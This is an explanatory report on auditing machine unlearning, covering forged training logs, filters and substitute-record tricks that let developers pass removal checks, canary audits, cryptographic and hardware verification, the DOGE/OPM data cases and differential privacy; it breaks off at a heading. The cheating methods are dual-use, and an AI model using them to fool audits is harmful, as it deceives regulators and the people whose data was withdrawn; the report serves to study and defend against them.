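An auditor who has only the model can sometimes show that it still contains a withdrawn record, but cannot show that a record is gone. Training on different records can produce nearly the same weights, and a developer who knows which test the auditor will run can often pass it without removing anything. If the agency plants artificial records at random before training, the auditor can get strong evidence that a removal failed, but still cannot prove that one succeeded.

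### Different records, same weights

Suppose the toy model, which predicts one amount for every benefit claim, currently predicts £250, and the next training batch holds two claims, for £100 and £600. The average slope of the squared error is −200. A batch with claims for £300 and £400 has the same average slope, so it would move the weight by the same amount. If the £600 claimant later withdraws her data, nobody can tell from the weight whether the developer used her claim.

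Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an auditor cannot tell from a model's weights alone whether a record has been unlearned. Researchers often count a record as unlearned if the edited weights are close to weights that training without the record could have produced. But if training on other people's records could have produced the existing weights, the model already meets that definition, even though it was trained on the record and the developer has changed nothing. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning makes sense only as a description of a process, so an auditor has to check evidence of what the developer did.

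A dishonest developer could use the same fact to forge a training log, which lists the weights and the batch at each step:

1. Find every step whose batch contained Mei Lin's record. If training went over the data a dozen times, there will be about a dozen.
2. Draw many random batches from everyone else's records.
3. For each of these batches, calculate where the step would have led from the same starting weights.
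4. Keep the batch that ends closest to the weights in the log, and write it in place of the original.

The model is unchanged, but the log now describes a training run that never used the person's record. Changing the log takes far less computing than retraining the model.

With one weight, an exact match is easy to find. Foresight has 243 million weights, and a replacement batch would have to match the step for all of them at once, so the match can only be approximate. Large batches help the forger, because they average out the differences between individual records. Thudi and colleagues show that

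P(batch's step is at least ε from the average step) ≤ σ² / (bε²)

where b is the number of records in the batch and σ² measures how much the steps for single records vary. Two large batches will therefore usually both land near the average, and so near each other. In a test on a small network that reads handwritten digits, with batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps ended about a millionth of a unit from the original weights.

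### Would an auditor notice a forged log?

Rerunning an honest log also gives slightly different weights, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. A forger has to stay within that normal error. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured honest and forged errors on models trained on tables, images and text in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. For the type of digit-recognition network that Thudi's team used, honest reruns on the same hardware differed by about a hundred-millionth, a hundred times less than the forged steps. At standard precision, when a forger had to replace every record in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error.

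One person's withdrawal is harder to check, because the forger can keep the rest of the batch. In this case, Suliman and colleagues found errors about ten to nearly 100,000 times as large as honest ones. In a low-precision number format often used for large models, some forgeries produced errors no larger than honest ones. Forging worked best on records that the model already predicted well, because they barely affect the training step. A developer could therefore hide a typical patient's record more easily than that of a patient with a rare history.

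The auditor also has to decide how much error to accept. Genuine logs showed larger errors when the researchers reran them on a different type of processor, so a strict auditor whose hardware differs from the developer's could reject an honest developer's logs.

Theory also suggests that forgery leaves detectable signs. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that, for several kinds of model, only a tiny share of possible data points can stand in for a given one. A forger is very unlikely to draw such a point by chance and would have to construct unusual points, which a statistical check of the log could detect. *zkUnlearner* (2025), which proposes a stronger check using cryptographic proofs of unlearning, still includes specific defences against forging.

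All these checks need a log with saved weights. An auditor who has just the finished model has nothing to rerun and can only test how the model behaves.

### How a developer can pass the test

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, designed two ways to cheat. The first retrains the model without the withdrawn records, but wherever training would have used Mei Lin's record, it uses that of the most similar patient with the same outcome. The log is genuine, so an auditor who reruns it finds no error. The method was also tested using training images that data owners had marked with a small pattern and a false label. The owners asked for these images to be removed, then checked whether the pattern still triggered the false label. Models retrained this way passed almost exactly as often as honestly retrained ones.

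In a test on small photographs, the dishonestly trained model scored 82 to 84 out of 100 on the withdrawn images, compared with 84 for the honestly retrained model and 100 for the original. It had therefore kept very little that was specific to those images, which makes this method less alarming. It also took slightly longer to train than the honestly retrained model.

The second method is more dangerous because it keeps almost everything in the original log. It slightly changes the saved weights and replaces the batches that contained withdrawn records. The resulting model still scored 100 on the withdrawn photographs. A lenient auditor would accept most of its steps, which had errors below 0.001, but that limit is about a thousand times the largest error Suliman's team measured in honest training at standard precision. The test with marked images also exposed this method almost every time.

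An auditor who sees only the model's answers is easier to fool. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, put a filter in front of an unchanged image classifier. When a query matched a withdrawn image, the filter returned the answer for another image of the same kind that the model had never trained on. It passed all other queries to the model. Three standard tests, including the likelihood-ratio attack, accepted this as genuine removal 97.7% of the time on average.

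Auditors can get around such a filter by running the weights on their own computers. That would not help against the researchers' other trick, which is for requests to remove a whole category of images. It changes only the weights of the network's final layer, and it succeeded 97.0% of the time. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) reports that developers can also get past existing checks by fine-tuning the model.

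Zhou and colleagues propose a test that is harder to fool. It compares the signals inside the original and edited models, and checks whether they changed more for the withdrawn images than for similar images that stayed. It rejected over 99% of the fakes. However, the auditor needs the original model and access to its inner layers, and must be sure that the developer has handed over the model actually in use. In the main experiments on individual images, the researchers withdrew 10% of the training set at once, a far larger share than one patient in 57 million. The test also accepted the result 65% of the time when they removed only three quarters of the images on the list.

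### What a clean result is worth

Even if the developer is honest, a test may find nothing because it is too weak. The OLMo attack, for instance, caught only 3.8% of the documents that the model had processed once, at a 1% false positive rate. If an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that Mei Lin's record still influences a model, and a test of that quality doesn't flag it, the chance falls only to 49.3%.

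Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, show how much an audit's verdict can depend on the data. Their auditor divides a pool of data into batches and chooses half of them at random for training. The unlearning method then removes that half, and the auditor guesses from the final model which half it was. After many repetitions, the auditor converts the number of correct guesses into a minimum value for ε, the number that sets the limit in certified removal. That limit loosens very quickly as ε rises.

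The auditor tested gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning on the remaining data. On small photographs, ε was at least 79.5, so the removal had clearly failed. On Shakespeare's plays, the lower bound was just 0.17, so an agency that had tested the method only on text would have seen almost nothing wrong.

The audit also found a minimum close to zero for a method with a mathematical guarantee, even with settings that guaranteed only ε = 100,000, which is no protection. Either the method removes data much better than its guarantee requires, or the auditor missed what remained. Sarmasarkar and colleagues raise this question. Their audit repeats training and removal dozens of times, so it assesses a method. An agency would still need evidence about the particular model it holds.

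### Why membership tests can't prove use either

Even after a test flags a model, an auditor who wants to accuse the developer of keeping Mei Lin's record needs to know how often the test would flag a model that had never used it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can know this for large commercial models, because outsiders don't know what else was in the training data and training another such model without the record would cost too much.

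Testing the model on other people's records does not show how likely the test is to be wrong about a particular person. Suppose half of all models trained without Mei Lin's record would predict her heart failure very well. The test could give no false alarms on 1,000 patients known to be absent from the training data, yet still have a 50% chance of wrongly indicating that her record was used.

Zhang, Das and colleagues add that a model can learn a record's contents from other sources, as it can learn the plot of Harry Potter from fan pages. Similarly, a tax model could learn someone's salary from their employer's payroll report without being trained on that person's tax return.

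An agency that holds the records is better placed to audit a model than an outsider, because it knows what data it supplied and may be able to retrain the model. But retraining Foresight without Mei Lin's record, to see how such a model behaves, would already produce the model she asked for. A developer might also use a forged log to dispute an accusation that the model was trained on her record. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) examines this tactic.

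### Planting records by coin flip

Canaries, the artificial records that researchers plant in training data, solve the problem of the unknown false positive rate if somebody chooses them at random. Suppose an auditor writes 1,000 equally plausible salary histories for an invented taxpayer, picks one by lottery and adds it to the training data. Later the auditor ranks all 1,000 by how likely the model finds them. If the model never used the planted history, its rank is a matter of luck, and

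false positive rate ≤ k / N

where N is the number of alternatives and k is the lowest rank that the auditor accepts as evidence. A planted history among the top ten would therefore be a false alarm at most 1% of the time, however the developer trained the model.

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) describes a version with many canaries that needs only one trained model. An agency could adapt it to test a withdrawal:

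1. Before training, the auditor invents 100 patients and flips a coin for each. Those who get heads go into the training data, and the others stay out. Only the auditor keeps the list.
2. The developer trains the model.
3. The agency sends the developer a list of records to withdraw, with the included canaries mixed in among real patients.
4. The developer hands over a model that supposedly no longer depends on any of them.
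5. The auditor calculates the model's loss on all 100 canaries, then guesses "in" for the 50 with the lowest loss and "out" for the rest.

If the removal worked, nothing in the model depends on the coin flips, so each guess has a 50% chance of being right. The probability of at least 65 correct guesses is then

P = [C(100, 65) + C(100, 66) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0018

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k canaries from 100. Chance gives a score this high about 0.2% of the time, so 65 is strong evidence that the canaries still influence the model. A score of 60 is weaker evidence, since chance gives at least that 2.8% of the time, and 55 means little, at 18%. The auditor doesn't need to know how a model without the canaries would behave, because the coin flips alone determine these probabilities.

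A score of 35 would be just as suspicious. It would mean that the model now assigns a lower probability to the included canaries than to the ones left out, which can happen when a developer overcorrects while training the model to forget withdrawn records.

A score near 50 is consistent with removal but doesn't prove it. With exactly 50 correct, the auditor can rule out, at 95% confidence, only traces strong enough to make more than about 59% of guesses right. If fainter traces make 55% of guesses right, an auditor who treats a score of 59 or more as a failed removal would detect them only about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 canaries and an equally strict threshold, the auditor would detect them about 93% of the time.

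The auditor should also run the test on the original model. If the score falls from 80 to 52 after the withdrawal, the developer has at least changed something. If the original model also scored 52, the canaries never left enough of a trace for the test to be useful. Even if the score falls, the material might have been suppressed rather than removed. An auditor who has the weights could round them or fine-tune the model a little and test again, since both methods have brought back suppressed material.

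The auditor can also guess only about the canaries with the highest and lowest scores, which helps if the model memorised just a few. The auditor must fix the number of guesses in advance, because trying many different numbers and reporting the best result will produce lucky scores much more often than 0.2% of the time. Using a single training run saves a lot of computing, but *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) notes that it can give less precise results than repeated runs.

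### Can an agency put invented people in its records?

Canaries should go only into the copy that the agency prepares for training, because an invented taxpayer in a live database might receive a refund or a tax demand. Even in the training copy, they can do some harm. Fifty invented patients among 57 million would hardly matter, but 500 on a register of 10,000 would make up almost 5% of the data. Ten invented cases of a disease with 570 real patients might also affect forecasts for those patients.

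The agency could use real patients instead of invented ones, whose records might not behave like real ones. It would flip a coin for each of these patients and leave those who get tails out of the training data. The agency would then have to withdraw the patients who got heads along with those who had asked to leave, but losing a few hundred patients would do little harm to a national model.

Keeping canaries secret is harder, because an invented patient may have no matching entry in linked datasets, or may stop generating events on the day the auditor finished writing the record. A developer who spotted the canaries could remove them properly and ignore everyone else on the withdrawal list. If the agency's own staff train the model, somebody independent has to plant the canaries and keep the list of which records they are. The auditor must also run the weights directly, because a filter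 like the one Zhou and colleagues built would hide every record on the withdrawal list, including the canaries.

Even a secret canary may be a poor stand-in for a real record. According to *Detectability without Interference* (2026), an audit's quality depends heavily on the auditor's choice of canaries. Unusual canaries tend to leave stronger traces, but data cleaning may remove them before they have any effect. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), a defence applied during training filtered out about three quarters of 500 deliberately mislabelled images, and the measured leakage fell substantially. If an agency's software discarded canaries in the same way, the auditor would score about 50 whether or not the developer had removed anyone's record.

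*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) recommends canaries that resemble the real data but are unique. Its researchers had a language model write artificial emails for a test on Enron's email archive. They also advise planting canaries in the training run that produces the final model, so the audit applies to the model people will use. Realistic canaries would suit patients' records too, but they may leave very faint traces, as Stibbe and colleagues' planted labels did. Success with ordinary canaries would also be weak evidence about a patient with a rare history, whose record the model is more likely to have memorised.

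*Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) criticises existing checks because they nearly always require changes to the data before training and mostly cover only a small set of records chosen in advance. An agency that plans to train a model can put canaries in the data first. It can't add them after training, so canaries can help audit a withdrawal from Foresight only if somebody planted some before its training began.

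## What evidence beyond the model would an auditor need?

An auditor would need to know how the developer made the current model, and where else the records and earlier models have gone. Cryptographic methods can supply good evidence of how a model was made, but they can't show that nobody kept another copy of the records or trained a second model. For that, the auditor depends on inventories, access logs and a legal power to demand them. When US auditors asked six federal agencies for such documents, two gave them nothing and the other four gave too little.

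### Fixing the dataset before training

A developer who forges a training log chooses replacement batches after training has finished. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a log that makes this much harder. It relies on a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one digit in one blood test changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share one. The developer would do the following:

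1. Hash each record, d₁ to dₙ, then hash all the results together with a random number r:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

2. Feed the seed into a public random-number generator, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the records.
3. Train in that order and save the weights at regular intervals. Each saved set is a checkpoint.
4. Give the auditor the data, the code and the checkpoints.

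The auditor recalculates the seed from the logged dataset and checks that the starting weights and the order of the training data follow from it. If the developer trained on Mei Lin's record and later deletes it from the log, the shortened dataset has a different seed, which requires different starting weights and a completely different order. The saved checkpoints then no longer match the log. A developer also can't pass off an edited copy of the old model as a retrained one, because retraining has to start from the weights set by the new seed.

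An earlier scheme, proof of learning, had no such rule. Jia and colleagues proposed it in 2021 so that a company could prove it had trained a model itself. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a trust to manage public training data, describes the log this requires: the weights at each checkpoint, a list of the data used to produce them, and details such as the state of the training program. The verifier reruns the training from one checkpoint to the next and rejects the proof if the result differs too much from the logged weights.

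Other researchers soon found ways to cheat proof of learning. A developer could choose supposedly random starting weights close to the finished model's, then invent a short training run connecting the two. It could also create artificial records, or reorder real ones, to push the weights in a chosen direction. Both tricks depend on the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights or the order of the records, which the seed removes. Proof of learning also only had to defeat cheats who spent less on computing than the original training cost, and a developer who wants to hide unlawful data may be willing to spend more.

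### Checking the log

Choi and colleagues wanted tests that cost far less than repeating the run. One of them uses the fact that a model briefly memorises what it has just trained on. For each record d and checkpoint W, the auditor calculates

M = average loss on held-out records − loss on d

On average, M was highest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the record, and then it faded. Invented checkpoints don't show this pattern. The auditor also measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints, because a join between two separate runs shows up as a jump. Where something looks wrong, the auditor replays that segment of the training and calculates

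error = distance between replayed and logged weights ÷ average distance the weights moved in the segment

Honest logs also produce small errors, because of rounding in the hardware.

The main experiments trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. By sampling 1% of the data, the researchers detected separate runs that had been spliced together and invented checkpoints. They could also tell when the developer had skipped as few as 5% of the records it claimed to have used. These tests would add about 1.3% to the cost of training, not counting any replays.

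Undeclared additions are harder to catch, and they are what matters after a withdrawal. Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor doesn't know which extra records to look for, so the memorisation test doesn't help. They say that their method would miss a modest addition in a few segments, and that any check using little compute will almost certainly miss a change to a few records, such as those of one patient among 57 million.

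If the developer slipped Mei Lin's record into each of a dozen passes over the data, an auditor who replayed a random 1% of the run would have about an 11% chance of including at least one affected segment. Replaying 22% would raise the chance to 95%. To be detected, the extra record must also change the weights by more than the rounding error. For a model like Foresight, the auditor could replay the whole run because it was so short. The auditor would need the same type of processor the developer used, and the developer would need to have kept a full log.

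When auditing a withdrawal, the auditor also has an advantage that Choi and colleagues did not assume, which is that the agency knows exactly which records should be missing. The auditor can calculate M for those records at every checkpoint of the new run. If the developer had secretly trained on the withdrawn records of a whole hospital's patients, their average M should jump just after the segment that contained them. The signal from one patient would probably be too faint to detect, particularly in a model that memorises as little as the hospital model Stibbe and colleagues tested.

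The difficulty of detecting a single hidden record may not matter much, because a developer has little to gain by secretly training on one patient's withdrawn record out of millions. The developer is much more likely to include it by accident, for example by loading an old training file. The record will then be in the declared dataset, where the auditor can find it. A developer has more reason to cheat when an agency recalls a whole dataset, but a hidden addition of that size is large enough to detect.

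If an agency published the hash of every training record, anyone who held Mei Lin's exact record could hash it and learn for certain whether it was in the training data. The agency can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it, or by publishing only the final fingerprint. Comparing hashes also can't prove that she is absent, because changing one date in a record changes its hash, so the auditor has to be able to search the records themselves.

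That means letting the auditor see sensitive data, which Choi and colleagues regard as a significant obstacle. Shavit's earlier paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), suggests running the checks on a group of computers with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The auditor would hold only hashes of the data and weights, and learn only whether the log passed. A secure data environment like NHS England's already has some of these features.

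### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data that went into it. The developer publishes hashes of the dataset and the finished weights. The developer then rewrites every training step as equations between whole numbers and produces a short file that it could not feasibly have made unless the equations held. The auditor checks the file with a public program. The arithmetic uses whole numbers and a fixed rounding rule, so a developer cannot disguise cheating as hardware error.

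The obstacle is the time needed to generate a proof. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues proved the training of an image classifier with 10 million weights. Each training step, on a batch of only 16 images, took about 15 minutes to prove. Checking the finished proof took about a tenth of a second. At that rate, proving 18,000 steps, the length of Choi's GPT-2 run, would take about six months. The GPT-2 run itself would probably take longer to prove, because the model had 12 times as many weights and used far larger batches.

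Proving that a model gave a particular answer takes much less computation than proving how it was trained. zkLLM, a system also from 2024, could produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. An auditor could use the proof to confirm that the model now serving doctors or tax officials is the one that passed the audit, which testing the weights alone can't do.

Eisenhofer and colleagues extended the idea to withdrawal in 2022. In their scheme, which they tried on small models, the developer keeps a list of hashes of withdrawn records. After each request, it proves that it trained the current model on a particular dataset and that the dataset contains none of the listed records. Mei Lin could check this proof herself. But the proof compares hashes, so a developer could change one code in her record, train on the altered version, and truthfully prove that the original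 was absent. The agency can prevent this by hashing the records itself before handing them over, and accepting only proofs about datasets built from those hashes.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can sign a statement about what they have run. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When a program starts, the chip hashes it and encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change it. The program checks the hash of the dataset, trains the model and hashes the resulting weights. The chip then signs a statement that this program turned this dataset into these weights, and the auditor verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

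Producing a signed statement from the chip is far faster than producing a zero-knowledge proof, because the chip does the ordinary calculation. Nvidia's H100 was the company's first graphics processor with full support for this protection, which slowed typical language model queries by less than 7% in a 2024 benchmark by Zhu and colleagues. Training across many processors may slow down more, since they have to encrypt the data that passes between them. Foresight's A10 processors lack this protection, so they could not have produced a signed statement of its original training.

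The auditor has to trust both the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering. In 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing under $1,000. The attacker needed physical access to the computer, which a remote hacker wouldn't have, but the organization being audited may own the computer. It would be safer for the agency or a third party to house the machines.

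### Copies and second models

All three methods connect one dataset to one model, so no test of the declared run could reveal what else the developer has kept or trained. A developer could retrain without the withdrawn records, pass every check, and still keep the old weights on another disk. It could also train a second, undisclosed model on the withdrawn records.

Shavit proposes addressing part of this problem by monitoring the computers. Specialised chips would occasionally record a hash of the weights they were processing, and inspectors would later ask the owner to account for a sample of those hashes. The proposal targets the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips. A model like Foresight needs only eight processors, and inspectors could hardly watch every group of that size in the country. Monitoring training would also not detect a saved copy of the weights, because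 saving one involves no training.

Confidence that no other copy exists therefore has to come from controls on the records themselves. If the data never left a secure environment and staff checked every export, the auditor can go through a finite list of places where a copy might be. The auditor can't make such a list if people copied the data elsewhere without logging it.

### DOGE and the federal personnel files

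An executive order of 20 January 2025 created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and required agencies to give it "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and IT systems, according to GAO's *DOGE* (2026). Court records and audits show that DOGE staff got access to many federal databases. These inquiries were about access and security and do not establish that anyone trained an AI model on the records.

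The fullest evidence comes from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency. Its files cover tens of millions of past, present and would-be federal workers, and include Social Security numbers, bank details and health insurance information. The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), a union, and other plaintiffs sued in February 2025. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) says, based on OPM's own documents, that 16 DOGE agents received administrative access to at least 14 systems. Career IT staff were best placed to notice a large download, but the memorandum says OPM took away some of these employees' access, so they could not see what the DOGE engineers were doing.

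On 20 October 2026, Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had broken the Privacy Act. OPM violated both the limits on disclosing records and the duty to keep them secure, according to *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026), a post by one of the plaintiffs' lawyers. Cote found no credible reason why DOGE needed the personal data, since earlier modernisation projects had managed without it (FedScoop, *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*, 2026).

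The government argued that the agents were OPM employees and that the court did not need to order anything further. The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026) reports that the government said no DOGE agent still had access, and that OPM had found no evidence that anyone had extracted the plaintiffs' data or shared it improperly. AFGE cites testimony from OPM's former chief information officer that OPM employees extracted personal information and gave it to DOGE agents at least twice. The two accounts might be compatible if OPM regarded those transfers as proper, or if the transfers did not include the plaintiffs' records. AFGE also says that OPM chose not to investigate whether records had moved elsewhere, which, if true, makes its failure to find evidence only weak evidence that the data stayed put.

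Cote has not yet decided on a remedy. AFGE's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) asks her to make DOGE, its agents and any third party delete the copies they hold. It also asks for a plan to address the security risks and an accurate account of every disclosure to DOGE agents. The account matters as much as the deletion, because nobody can check that all the copies are gone without knowing who received one. The Privacy Act requires agencies to log disclosures to outsiders, but not to their own staff who need the records for their work. Treating DOGE agents as OPM employees could therefore also let the government claim that it had no duty to log disclosures to them.

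The request covers "copies" but does not mention models, whereas the FTC's deletion orders explicitly include algorithms made from the data. If somebody were later found to have trained a model on OPM's files, the parties would have to argue about whether its weights counted as a copy.

### What the courts could compel

Cote made OPM produce some evidence, the *DOGE Access Report* (2025), which OPM filed in August 2025. The report is a sworn summary of each agent's permissions, but it covers only those still in force on 20 June 2025, the date of her preliminary injunction against further access. An agent who copied a database in February and lost access in May might not appear in it.

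In December 2025 Cote also denied the union's request for more discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit makes the other hand over evidence. The case was about whether OPM broke the law when it granted access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*. A court can rule on that without finding out where every file went, but an auditor would need that information to verify a withdrawal.

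A case about the Social Security Administration may get further. According to AFGE's memorandum, which cites a court filing in that case, a DOGE team member there emailed at least 1,000 people's records to an adviser at DOGE, and DOGE affiliates put agency records on an unapproved outside server. A Maryland judge has opened discovery into allegations that DOGE defied her orders to stop accessing the agency's data, and she refused to rescind that order, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*. CyberScoop reports whistleblower disclosures about an alleged attempt at the agency to pool several agencies' data in a "master database". Such a database could be used to train a model, but the allegation is only about combining the records.

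### An audit without the documents

GAO, Congress's audit office, spent 18 months examining what DOGE teams could access at six agencies and published the results on 29 September 2026. Four of the agencies reported that their DOGE teams had access to a combined total of more than 23 systems. GAO could not determine whether team members could view personal information or change data in those systems. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not tell GAO which systems their teams could use.

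The documents GAO did get were incomplete. The Department of Education supplied signed IT rules for five of its six DOGE team members and ignored repeated requests for the sixth. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau showed that six members had attended a privacy briefing and four had completed security training, but offered no evidence about the rest.

FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) describes the agencies' reasons for withholding information from GAO. Three cited lawsuits or the nature of the information. The consumer bureau complained of an "undue burden". The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's lawyer said that GAO had no authority to audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, its senior minority-party lawmaker. GAO replied that it had a statutory right to the information and had routinely obtained and protected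 such material. Some caution about security details is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why an agency would refuse to name the systems.

Where GAO got proper records, it reached firmer conclusions. It reported in April 2026 that a DOGE team had broad access to three Treasury payment systems, and that one member sent unencrypted payment information to a team at another agency without approval. At the National Labor Relations Board, it used sign-in logs and found no evidence that DOGE staff had accessed the systems between 16 April and 25 July 2025. But an IT employee at the board had alleged that DOGE arrived and accessed its case files in March, before that period began, so the logs, even if accurate, don't show whether the allegation is true.

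### Missing paperwork at the IRS

An agency can also fail an audit because its staff did not document their data checks. In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, reported on five of the agency's AI uses. Only one of them had documents describing how staff had tested the data, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). IRS managers said that staff had done the checks but had not prioritised documenting or standardising them. The agency agreed to adopt standard procedures.

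Five cases are a small sample, and TIGTA was asking whether the data were good enough, not whether anyone could remove a taxpayer's records from them. But an agency that can't show how it tested a dataset may also struggle to show which returns were in it, especially after losing staff who might have remembered.

### The minimum file

An auditor of a withdrawal would need at least the following:

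| Item | What it should contain | What it lets the auditor check |
|---|---|---|
| Data inventory | Every copy of the records, with its location, holder, purpose and hash | Which copies may remain and which should be gone |
| Lineage | Which people's records went into which training run, and how staff prepared them | Whether the new run left out the right people |
| Access logs | Who read, copied or exported the records, from the first day of access | Where an undeclared copy could have come from |
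| Checkpoints | Saved weights, with the code, settings and order of the data | Whether the declared run produced the model |
| List of derivatives | Fine-tuned copies, imitation models, synthetic data and backups, and who received them | What else may need to be deleted or rebuilt |
| Power to compel | A legal right to enter, copy, search and question people under oath | Whether the other five items are complete |

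The items are useful mainly in combination. An inventory lists only what somebody chose to declare, but if the access logs show an export that isn't in it, the auditor knows where to look. People who can't use the records themselves should therefore hold the logs. According to AFGE, some of the OPM staff who would normally have watched the systems had lost their access.

A single withdrawal needs a smaller investigation. For Mei Lin, the auditor could check that her code was gone from the training file, that the hash of the cleaned file matched the one logged for the new run, and that the new model had replaced the old one. The auditor would need the full file if a dataset were recalled or if the agency were not trusted.

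Keeping this evidence conflicts with the withdrawal. The old checkpoints were trained on the withdrawn records, the lineage file shows who asked for withdrawal, and replaying the original run requires the original data. The auditor could take a sealed copy, finish the checks and then destroy it, keeping only the hashes. If an old training file turned up years later on a contractor's server, those hashes would identify it, unless someone had altered it.

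### Who could hold the power to compel?

In Britain and the EU, data protection regulators are the obvious choice of auditor. The ICO can order public bodies and companies to hand over information, inspect their systems and ask a court for a warrant. It is independent of the agency and the developer, but it has not published its findings on Foresight, which shows that a regulator can investigate without telling patients much about what it found.

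The United States has no equivalent regulator, and the existing bodies each have a weakness. GAO has a right to agencies' records but must sue if they refuse, and a court dismissed the suit it brought against Vice President Cheney in 2002. Inspectors general such as TIGTA work closer to the records and can subpoena documents from contractors, but the president can remove them, and Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. Judges can punish people who defy them, but only after somebody sues, and Cote's refusal to allow further discovery shows that a lawsuit may leave the auditor's main question unanswered.

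An agency can give itself some of this power through a contract that requires a developer to keep the file, admit an independent auditor and name every recipient of the weights. That would work against a careless vendor, but not when the agency itself is under suspicion. Congress could fill that gap by setting a deadline after which a court must rule on a refusal to GAO, and by letting GAO order agencies to preserve records at the start of an audit. Preservation is urgent because many computer systems automatically delete old access logs, and GAO's DOGE audit took 18 months.

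## Can training be arranged so that withdrawal matters less?

An agency can train a model so that no single person's records affect it much, which leaves less to remove if that person withdraws. The main method, differential privacy, puts a mathematically provable limit on that effect, but it makes models less accurate and doesn't help when an agency recalls a whole dataset. Other arrangements keep the records out of the model's weights, or keep the model where the agency can still delete it.

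### A limit set before training

Suppose an agency trained its model many times with Mei Lin's record and many times without it. Each set of runs would produce a range of different models. Differential privacy requires the two ranges to be similar. For any set T of possible models,

P(model trained with her record is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(model trained without it is in T) + δ

The same must hold with the two sides swapped, and for every other person in the data. A smaller ε means a stricter limit, and δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the limit. Developers usually set δ below one divided by the number of people, according to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026). For 57 million people, that is less than two in a hundred million.

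Differential privacy gives everyone in the training data a guarantee in advance, which is why *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) describes it as approximating the effect of individual opt-outs. Certified removal gives a similar guarantee for a particular record after a developer has removed it.

Suppose a lender thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that an applicant's return was among the audited returns used to train a tax model. If we ignore δ, nothing the lender learns from the model can multiply those odds by more than e^ε, which is about 7.4 when ε = 2. The odds become at most 7.4 to 99, a probability of about 7%. This limit holds for any attack, even by someone who has every other taxpayer's return.

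The limit is weaker for groups. If all four members of a household are in the data, each can multiply the odds by up to 7.4, so the limit for the household is ε = 8, a factor of nearly 3,000. The guarantee would then allow a 1% suspicion that the agency used the family's returns to rise to 97%, though a real attack might achieve far less.

Differential privacy also protects the people in the original data when a model has been copied or used to make other models or data, which retraining the original model can't do. Further calculation on the model can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original records again. The same privacy limit therefore applies to fine-tuned copies, smaller imitation models and synthetic data made with the model, wherever they end up.

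Privacy-loss limits add up across training runs on the same records, so two models trained at ε = 2 have a combined limit of 4. If an agency retrained at that setting every month to honour withdrawals, the simple total for a patient who stayed in the data would reach 24 within a year. To lower that total, the agency would have to retrain less often or use a smaller ε for each run.

### Clipping and noise

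The usual training method is DP-SGD, which *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) set out. It changes how each training step treats the slopes that the records give. One record's slopes for all the weights together form its gradient. Each step of DP-SGD works like this:

1. Pick each record for the batch at random, with a small fixed probability.
2. Calculate each record's gradient g separately, and shrink it if its length ‖g‖ is above a limit C:

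clipped gradient = g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C)

3. Add up the clipped gradients. To the total for each weight, add random noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × C.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and move the weights as usual.

Suppose C = 1. A gradient of length 0.5 from a routine patient is unchanged, while a gradient of length 20 from a patient with a very rare history is scaled down to length 1. Clipping therefore mostly limits the influence of unusual records, which a model would otherwise memorise. The noise then hides much of the influence that remains.

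A program called an accountant tracks how much all the steps together could reveal, and the developer chooses σ to keep the total within the promised ε. Large datasets make this easier because all the records in a batch share the noise. An amount of noise that would ruin a model trained on 10,000 patients may do little harm to one trained on millions.

### A guarantee per what?

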